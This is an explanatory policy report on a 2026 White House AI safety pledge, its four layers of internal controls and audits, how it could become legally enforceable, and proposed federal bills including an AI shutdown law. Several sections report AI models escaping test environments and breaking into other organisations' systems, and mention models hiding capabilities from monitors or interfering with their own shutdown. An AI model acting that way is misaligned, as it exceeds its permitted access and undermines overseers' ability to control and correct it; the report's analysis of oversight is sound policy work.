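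## September to December 2026: the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page safety pledge at the White House. Trump posted it on his social media site that evening, but the testing framework his officials had finished in August was still secret. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 White House commitments, are not on the list.

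Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the pledge the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Most officials and reporters just call it "the accord".

### Four layers of control

The companies agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino describes in order:

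1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and after release. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Staff with enough authority check that the controls and monitoring work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
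3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent party assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure the company fixes what they found.

Suppose a developer doesn't want its agents to reach the internet during training. Its engineers install software to block and record every attempt. The internal team makes 50 attempts, three get through, and the team has the software repaired. The outside auditor then tries methods the team hadn't thought of, and two of them work. The board committee sees both results and asks when the company will close the remaining gaps.

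None of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop training or hold back a model, although the Seoul commitments of 2024 did so in principle. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but committed to the four steps without waiting for that.

Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the pledge or had already promised to. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety committee since 2024, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had accepted outside evaluation under the European code. The pledge probably adds more to the commitments of Meta, which refused to sign that code.

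### The incidents behind the pledge

The promise about hacking followed several accidents that summer. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Meta disclosed an incident in which a model had reached beyond its test environment. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems. Two senators wrote in a letter of 13 October that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. That number includes escapes as well as "other unexpected actions", so it gives little indication of how many incidents were dangerous.

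On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, the company's problem was that staff who noticed the risk could not get their superiors to act. The second and fourth layers address this weakness, as long as the internal team can take a complaint to the directors without the executives' permission.

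The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The pledge cannot have caused that decision, although the upcoming meeting may have influenced it.

The signatories disagreed with the administration about what the pledge had achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. The administration had little else to offer at the time. Trump had promised that morning not to support "guardrails", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had made an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete.

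### The task force and its first deadlines

Trump told reporters that the pledge was "morally binding" and that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

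The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the first dates. A Reuters report carried as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives four deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company should do | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Agreed |
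| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

The order is odd because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Its directors may then review compliance on the day those standards are due, before anyone has had time to test anything against them. At that first meeting, they can check whether the company has appointed people and written documents, but they can learn little about whether its controls work.

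The checking happens almost entirely inside the companies. Each has its own team, auditor and committee, and the White House announced no requirement to send their reports to the government. The task force can ask about progress, but it received no power to inspect laboratories or demand records. The companies have to make public only the process they announce by 31 December. They did not promise to publish the auditor's name, the scope of the audit or its findings.

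Missing a date carries no penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's fair view that the meeting "adds heft" to a "nonbinding" agreement. Officials who have set a date are likely to notice when it passes, and they control contracts and export licences. A company that remembers how Commerce treated Anthropic in June has a reason to be on time. But officials have not said how they would respond to a missed date, so their response is hard to predict.

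### How a public pledge can become enforceable

A company that signs a voluntary pledge can still create legal duties for itself by what it later says about the pledge. It could end up in court by at least five routes.

| Route | Who could act | What they would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer deception | The FTC, a state attorney general, sometimes a customer | The company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them |
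| California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | A frontier developer made a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk |
| Securities fraud | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or investors | The company misstated an important fact knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show that they relied on it and lost money as a result |
| Breach of contract | A customer whose contract includes the pledge | The company broke the clause and caused a loss |
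| Negligence | A person or firm harmed by a model | The company did not take reasonable care, and this caused the harm |

The FTC used the first route against Google, which paid $22.5 million in 2012 to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One charge was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the advertising industry's voluntary code. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It could seek a penalty from Google only because Google was already under an FTC order.

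The current FTC may not be eager to bring such a case. When Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball points out, not the FTC. State attorneys general could bring a case without his approval. Customers could also sue under some state laws, but in California they would have to show that the false claim cost them money. That would be hard, because few people who pay $20 a month for a chatbot chose it because of its auditor.

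SB 53 looks like the most direct route. It also forbids developers to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a developer announces in January that an independent auditor has tested its controls against hacking, when the auditor has only read its policies. California's attorney general could seek a penalty without identifying any customer who was deceived. The provision would not apply if the developer had announced nothing, which gives a cautious company a reason to keep quiet.

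Investors have the most money at stake, but courts distinguish between facts and aspirations. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive left over breaches of its ethics code, shareholders sued the company for having promoted that code. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because such codes are aspirational. In 2021 the same court let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for allegedly describing security problems as a mere possibility when it already knew of a flaw that exposed users' data. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A general promise of "robust internal controls" resembles Hewlett-Packard's code, whereas a claim to have hired an outside auditor by 31 December is a factual statement that can be false. The December deadlines therefore made the pledge easier to enforce, even though they carry no penalty.

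The rules are stricter for a company's first sale of shares to the public. Buyers can sue the company over an important false statement in the offering documents without proving that it intended to deceive. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such a warning protects a company less if the event it describes as possible has already happened.

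The fourth layer could also expose directors to lawsuits. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who make no honest effort to oversee a central risk. The state's supreme court allowed such a case in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) against the board of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. Directors of an AI company with a safety committee are in a better position than Blue Bell's, unless the committee's minutes show that it received an alarming audit and did nothing. Shareholders have to prove bad faith and seldom win, but the reports the pledge requires would be their best evidence.

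The pledge is probably not a contract. The government would have to show that it gave the companies something in return and that both sides meant to create a legal obligation, and Trump's phrase "morally binding" suggests they did not. A customer can make the four layers legally binding on its supplier by copying them into their contract. If the customer is a federal agency and the supplier knowingly lies about its auditor to get paid, the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss. An employee can bring that case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

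Negligence suits are starting to look possible, though the first case relies on a different law. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under a California statute on computer access, and that the plaintiffs argue the model's autonomy does not excuse the company. The pledge will not help them much, because it came more than two months after the break-in and courts generally do not accept later precautions as proof of earlier carelessness. The victim of a future break-in could show a jury that the developer had agreed in writing to prevent that kind of incident. But many states do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, which may be all that a hacked company suffers.

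### Whether outsiders can check it

Companies averaged 53 per cent on the White House commitments of 2023, which were hard to score because the wording was vague and evidence was missing. Outsiders can check a pledge only if it is precise, suits the company that makes it, and leaves public evidence.

The new pledge is more precise than its predecessor about who does the checking and, since December, about when. It is much less precise about what they check. Each company writes its own minimum standards, so one could require its controls to stop 99 per cent of escape attempts and another only 80, and both would meet the deadline. In September the companies promised to prevent "unintended" access, but the December statement refers to "unexpected" access. The new wording might not cover an escape that a developer expected but did not intend, and after a summer of escapes a developer could reasonably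 expect another.

The four layers suit some companies better than others. They fit Anthropic and OpenAI, whose main business is frontier models. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, and the pledge applies to companies "training and deploying" such models, so it doesn't cover what Nvidia's customers do with its hardware. At xAI, the directors responsible for the models also oversee rockets and satellites. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the board, so board independence means something different there.

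The commitment is weakest on public evidence. By 1 January anyone will be able to count how many of the six companies have announced a process, just as outsiders counted the safety frameworks promised at Seoul. But only people whom a company employs or pays will be able to see whether its process works. Publishing the auditor's name, the systems it could examine and the number of problems still open would take little effort and reveal few secrets.

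### Self-regulation, liability or rules for auditors

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the pledge. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but acknowledges that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Trump argued for this approach by saying that models are so complex that it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into them. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the pledge is an attempt to leave companies room to innovate, including in making models safer. These are good reasons to let companies design their own controls, but weaker reasons to let them keep the results to themselves.

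Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Liability can change a developer's financial incentives. Suppose that skipping a month of checks would earn a developer $300 million and add a 5 per cent chance of doing $10 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $500 million, but a developer that pays none of it gains $300 million. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to lose $200 million by skipping the checks, so it would run them. In practice, victims may be unable to trace the harm to the developer, and the developer may be unable to pay for a very large disaster, so liability would only partly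 remove the incentive to skip checks.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked instead for more public testing capacity. They wanted NIST's testing centre to have the money and expertise to keep up with frontier models, and federal laboratories to be able to test models independently, alongside qualified private testers. This would give the government its own evidence about whether a company's auditor had missed something.

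Some auditors want rules as well. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by one of them, argues that a credible market would protect the public and keep auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't." The auditor's firm sells audits and would probably gain from such rules, but the concern is sound. If one auditor charged $5 million to spend two months attacking a developer's controls and another charged $200,000 to spend a week reading its policies, the developer could meet the December deadline with either.

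Under the terms agreed on 3 December, each AI company hires its own auditor. Evidence from pollution control suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues described an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hired their own auditors. For half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they visited cut their emissions. A model's behaviour is harder to measure than factory emissions, which leaves an AI company's auditor even more room to please the client.

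## 2026: the case for keeping guidance and the proposals to replace it

Congress could require AI companies to hire independent auditors and decide who chooses them. Whether it should is part of an older debate about soft law. In June and July 2026, members of Congress, OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for binding federal rules on frontier models. None had become law by early December.

### Why governments use soft law

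Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has long argued that technology changes faster than legislatures and regulators can respond, a mismatch known as the pacing problem. In *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston Skees and Adam Thierer applied this argument to technologies such as drones and driverless cars. The US Transportation Department published its first guidance on driverless cars in September 2016 and updated it in 2017, 2018 and 2020. The House passed a driverless-car bill in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it.

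Specialists can also write and revise guidance themselves. About three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, NIST and two security agencies published advice on AI agents that escape their controls.

A statute written too early may lock in the wrong standard. In 1986 Congress required police to get a warrant for emails that a provider had stored for up to 180 days, but let them obtain older ones more easily. Storage was expensive then, so an email that old looked abandoned. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to end the distinction, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

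More recent evidence suggests that soft law can serve as a trial run for legislation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine schemes for governing frontier AI, including state bills, the European code and the Seoul commitments. All nine ask developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce their models' risks. State bills that resembled what companies already did tended to pass, while stricter ones failed. Legislators in California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bills before passing them, though Illinois kept it. Voluntary practice therefore gave lawmakers tested measures to copy, but it may also have limited them to what the companies would accept.

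Enforcement is the weak point of soft law. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 AI soft-law programmes created worldwide between 2001 and 2019. They found public mention of an enforcement or implementation mechanism in only about three in ten. The survey period ended before today's frontier models existed, and the survey counted mechanisms without measuring whether they worked. Marchant responds that others, such as insurers, customers and consumer-protection agencies, can enforce soft law indirectly.

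### Too strong and too weak

One group of critics thinks guidance is too strong because it lets officials govern without Congress, courts or publicity. Thierer made a version of this complaint when he called Commerce's June order against Anthropic "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The complaint is consistent with his defence of soft law, since he was defending advice that companies could decline.

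Other critics think guidance is too weak because a company will not follow it if putting safety first means losing its lead. Suppose two developers are about to launch rival models. Testing costs each one $40 million. A developer that launches while its rival is still testing takes $200 million of business from the rival. Each untested model also costs each company an expected $60 million, because a serious accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry. The table shows the change in one developer's profit.

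| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | −$40 million | −$300 million |
| **Developer skips the tests** | +$140 million | −$120 million |

The developer is $180 million better off if it skips the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and lose $120 million each, although testing would have cost each only $40 million. Guidance changes this only if official goodwill is worth more than $180 million. If skipping the tests were certain to bring a penalty above that amount, both companies would test and neither would pay it.

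The argument applies only to costly safeguards. A company gives up little by publishing a framework, and many did so voluntarily. But Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to hold back models even if rivals did not, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for legislation. On 10 June, two days before Commerce's letter, Amodei called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party". Both companies also have an interest in rules that they can afford to follow more easily than smaller rivals can.

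Both complaints are about the same gap: in June 2026 officials had no published standard between a request that a developer could refuse and a letter that shut down its product. Both groups of critics want Congress to define the danger, name the official who decides and give companies a way to appeal, but they disagree about how much power that official should have. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote after the letter that the government needed to address these risks in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way".

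Guidance clearly has the advantage in speed. Its advantage in expertise is smaller than it looks, because Congress can let the same specialists write binding rules through notice and comment. Competition supports the second group of critics' case, though an American statute would not slow a Chinese developer that stayed out of the American market. The risk of abuse supports the first group's case, but a statute would not remove that risk if it gave an official broad power with few limits.

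### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would have written CAISI into law and required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish risk reports and hire private auditors licensed by CAISI. A violation could cost $1 million, and some in the industry objected to the audits and data sharing (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also have overridden state laws for three years. Bullock called it the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it unless its limits on the states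 were narrowed and its federal powers somewhat strengthened.

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and earned more than $50 million would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the result.

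The largest developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also need a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would judge whether a developer's framework was good enough, while an ordinary audit would check only whether the developer followed it. At least every six months, the assessor would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not revise it first. These assessments would be a clear improvement on the audits agreed in December, although the developer would still choose and pay its assessor.

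Under the bill, developers could release a model without prior approval. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

Assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model could pass, even though most people would probably want that risk reduced further. Commerce could not make the test much stricter without departing from Congress's definition.

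The department could also raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The thresholds would need to fall if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power. A developer that built such a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would stay outside the act until Congress amended it, a problem defenders of soft law warn about.

### Two emergency powers

On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced another in response to the Hugging Face break-in. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large providers to be able to shut down their models and would let the homeland security secretary order them to do so. The bill does not provide for routine testing. CSIS notes that state legislators had dropped similar shutdown requirements after California's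 governor vetoed a 2024 bill that included one.

The table compares the two emergency powers with the letter that Commerce sent to Anthropic.

| | June 2026 letter | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting commerce and intelligence chiefs |
| Trigger | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened, such as a model interfering with its own shutdown |
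| Duration | Until another letter | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
| Appeal to the department | No set hearing | Apply within 10 days; decision within 30 more | Petition within 48 hours; decision within five days |
| Appeal to a court | At once, on narrow grounds | Only after a final order, except on constitutional grounds | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order |
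| Largest civil penalty | $300,000 or twice the transaction's value, per violation | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act would have given Anthropic better protection in some ways. The company said it had received only verbal evidence in June. At a hearing under the bill, the secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that it was adequate. A developer would also get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explained in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait.

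Court review would often come too late. If the secretary had issued a provisional order on 12 June, it could have lasted until 27 July. A final order issued on 27 July could then have run until 25 October. Anthropic's actual shutdown lasted 18 days, and a provisional order of that length under the bill could have ended before any court could consider whether the evidence supported it. The secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, though Congress would receive copies of both within three days.

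The Kill Switch Act has the opposite weakness. A developer could go to court immediately, but the order would have no expiry date, and a petition to the secretary would not pause it. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail. A bill that combined the FRONTIER Act's time limits with the Kill Switch Act's early access to court would protect companies better than either bill alone.

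Abuse is a particular concern with the second bill because its triggers are broad. They include a model hiding a capability from a monitoring system, even if nobody is harmed. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. The secretary would have to act proportionately, but an official who wanted to punish a developer could probably find an incident to cite.

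The bill might not cover the accident that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models broke out during a test. The government could argue that a test stops being structured once the model has left the controlled environment. Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add language on containment to that bill as well, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

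### Whether a statute would end informal pressure

Obernolte and Trahan tried to stop officials from bypassing the new procedure. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the emergency orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But that limit depends on the official's reason, so a future secretary could send another export-control letter and cite foreign military use, as Lutnick did, without mentioning a catastrophe. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

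Informal requests are even harder to control. The bill would make unauthorised restrictions unenforceable and let developers sue over them. But the request to delay GPT-5.6 was already unenforceable, and OpenAI agreed to it anyway. The bill might help most by giving a company a published procedure to cite when it refuses a request.

### The company plans and the evaluator's capacity

Under the federal plan OpenAI published on 2 June, CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models for severe risks before release, private auditors would check developers every year, and federal law would replace state laws on the same risks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, identifies the main limit on the evaluation: CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could launch anyway.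 The requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to evaluate models on time.

Suppose each evaluation takes ten specialists 30 days, and CAISI has 20 specialists. It can evaluate two models at a time, or about 24 a year. If five developers each release a major model every two months, they will submit 30 models a year, and at least six will reach the public without a full evaluation. If all five submit a model in the same month, CAISI will be unable to evaluate three of them.

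Anthropic proposed a different approach to blocking releases. Its plan, published on 10 June with Amodei's essay, is modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Qualified outside testers would test models for risks involving cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This power would need a time limit and right of appeal at least as firm as those in the FRONTIER Act.

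If developers had to wait for a result, CAISI's staff shortage would create a queue. The six extra models would take three months to clear, and the backlog would grow every year. The public would be safer from untested models, but a government could hold back a developer by underfunding the evaluator. A developer in a hurry gains from a slow CAISI under OpenAI's deadline, but has a reason to lobby for more evaluators under Anthropic's veto.

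The FDA faced a similar shortage, and in 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. Review times fell, although critics worry that the fees make the agency dependent on the industry. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them, not of testing their models.

Private assessors would share the work of testing models, but a market for their services has to be created first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the testing until approved private firms can take over. Khan adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment might be faster and more independent. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed in 2025 that the Energy Department test the most powerful models before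 release (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

### Guidance under a statute

Each plan would leave much of its substance to later documents. OpenAI's depends on tests for loss of control and for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. Those tests do not yet exist, and the plan leaves "severe risk" undefined. Anthropic's plan would need even firmer standards, because a developer whose model failed could lose the right to sell it. Khan compares the task with implementing a 2022 law on reporting cyber attacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

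Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write legislative rules on safety frameworks, assessors and which changes to a model count as substantial. That is ambitious for rules that must go through notice and comment. The duty to hire a licensed assessor would begin a year after the department licensed the first assessor with capacity to take a client, so it would never begin if no firm qualified.

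The bill would immediately and indefinitely override state rules on frontier-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, developers would not have to publish federal safety frameworks until March 2028. In the meantime, California might be unable to enforce its own framework law, unless a court interpreted the bill's ban on "new" state obligations as not covering existing ones. Khan warned of the same gap in OpenAI's plan.

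Under the bill, guidance could gain legal force. A licensed assessor would be liable for deaths or injuries in a catastrophe only if it committed wilful misconduct, and an assessor that followed its legal duties and the department's "guidelines, or recommendations" could not be guilty of such misconduct. Following a recommendation would therefore help protect assessors from lawsuits. The bill does not require notice and comment for recommendations, so a new administration could quickly change that part of the protection.

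The Kill Switch Act would need less technical guidance because it does not provide for routine testing. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to issue a binding rule on shutdown capability but 180 days to issue voluntary standards for shutting models down, so companies could have to comply with the rule for three months before they received the standards. CISA, already short of staff, would be responsible for both.

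### Prospects in Congress

The FRONTIER Act has been pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In June the House Science Committee advanced a narrower bill, Obernolte's proposal to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

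Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). They may be more willing to regulate, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.
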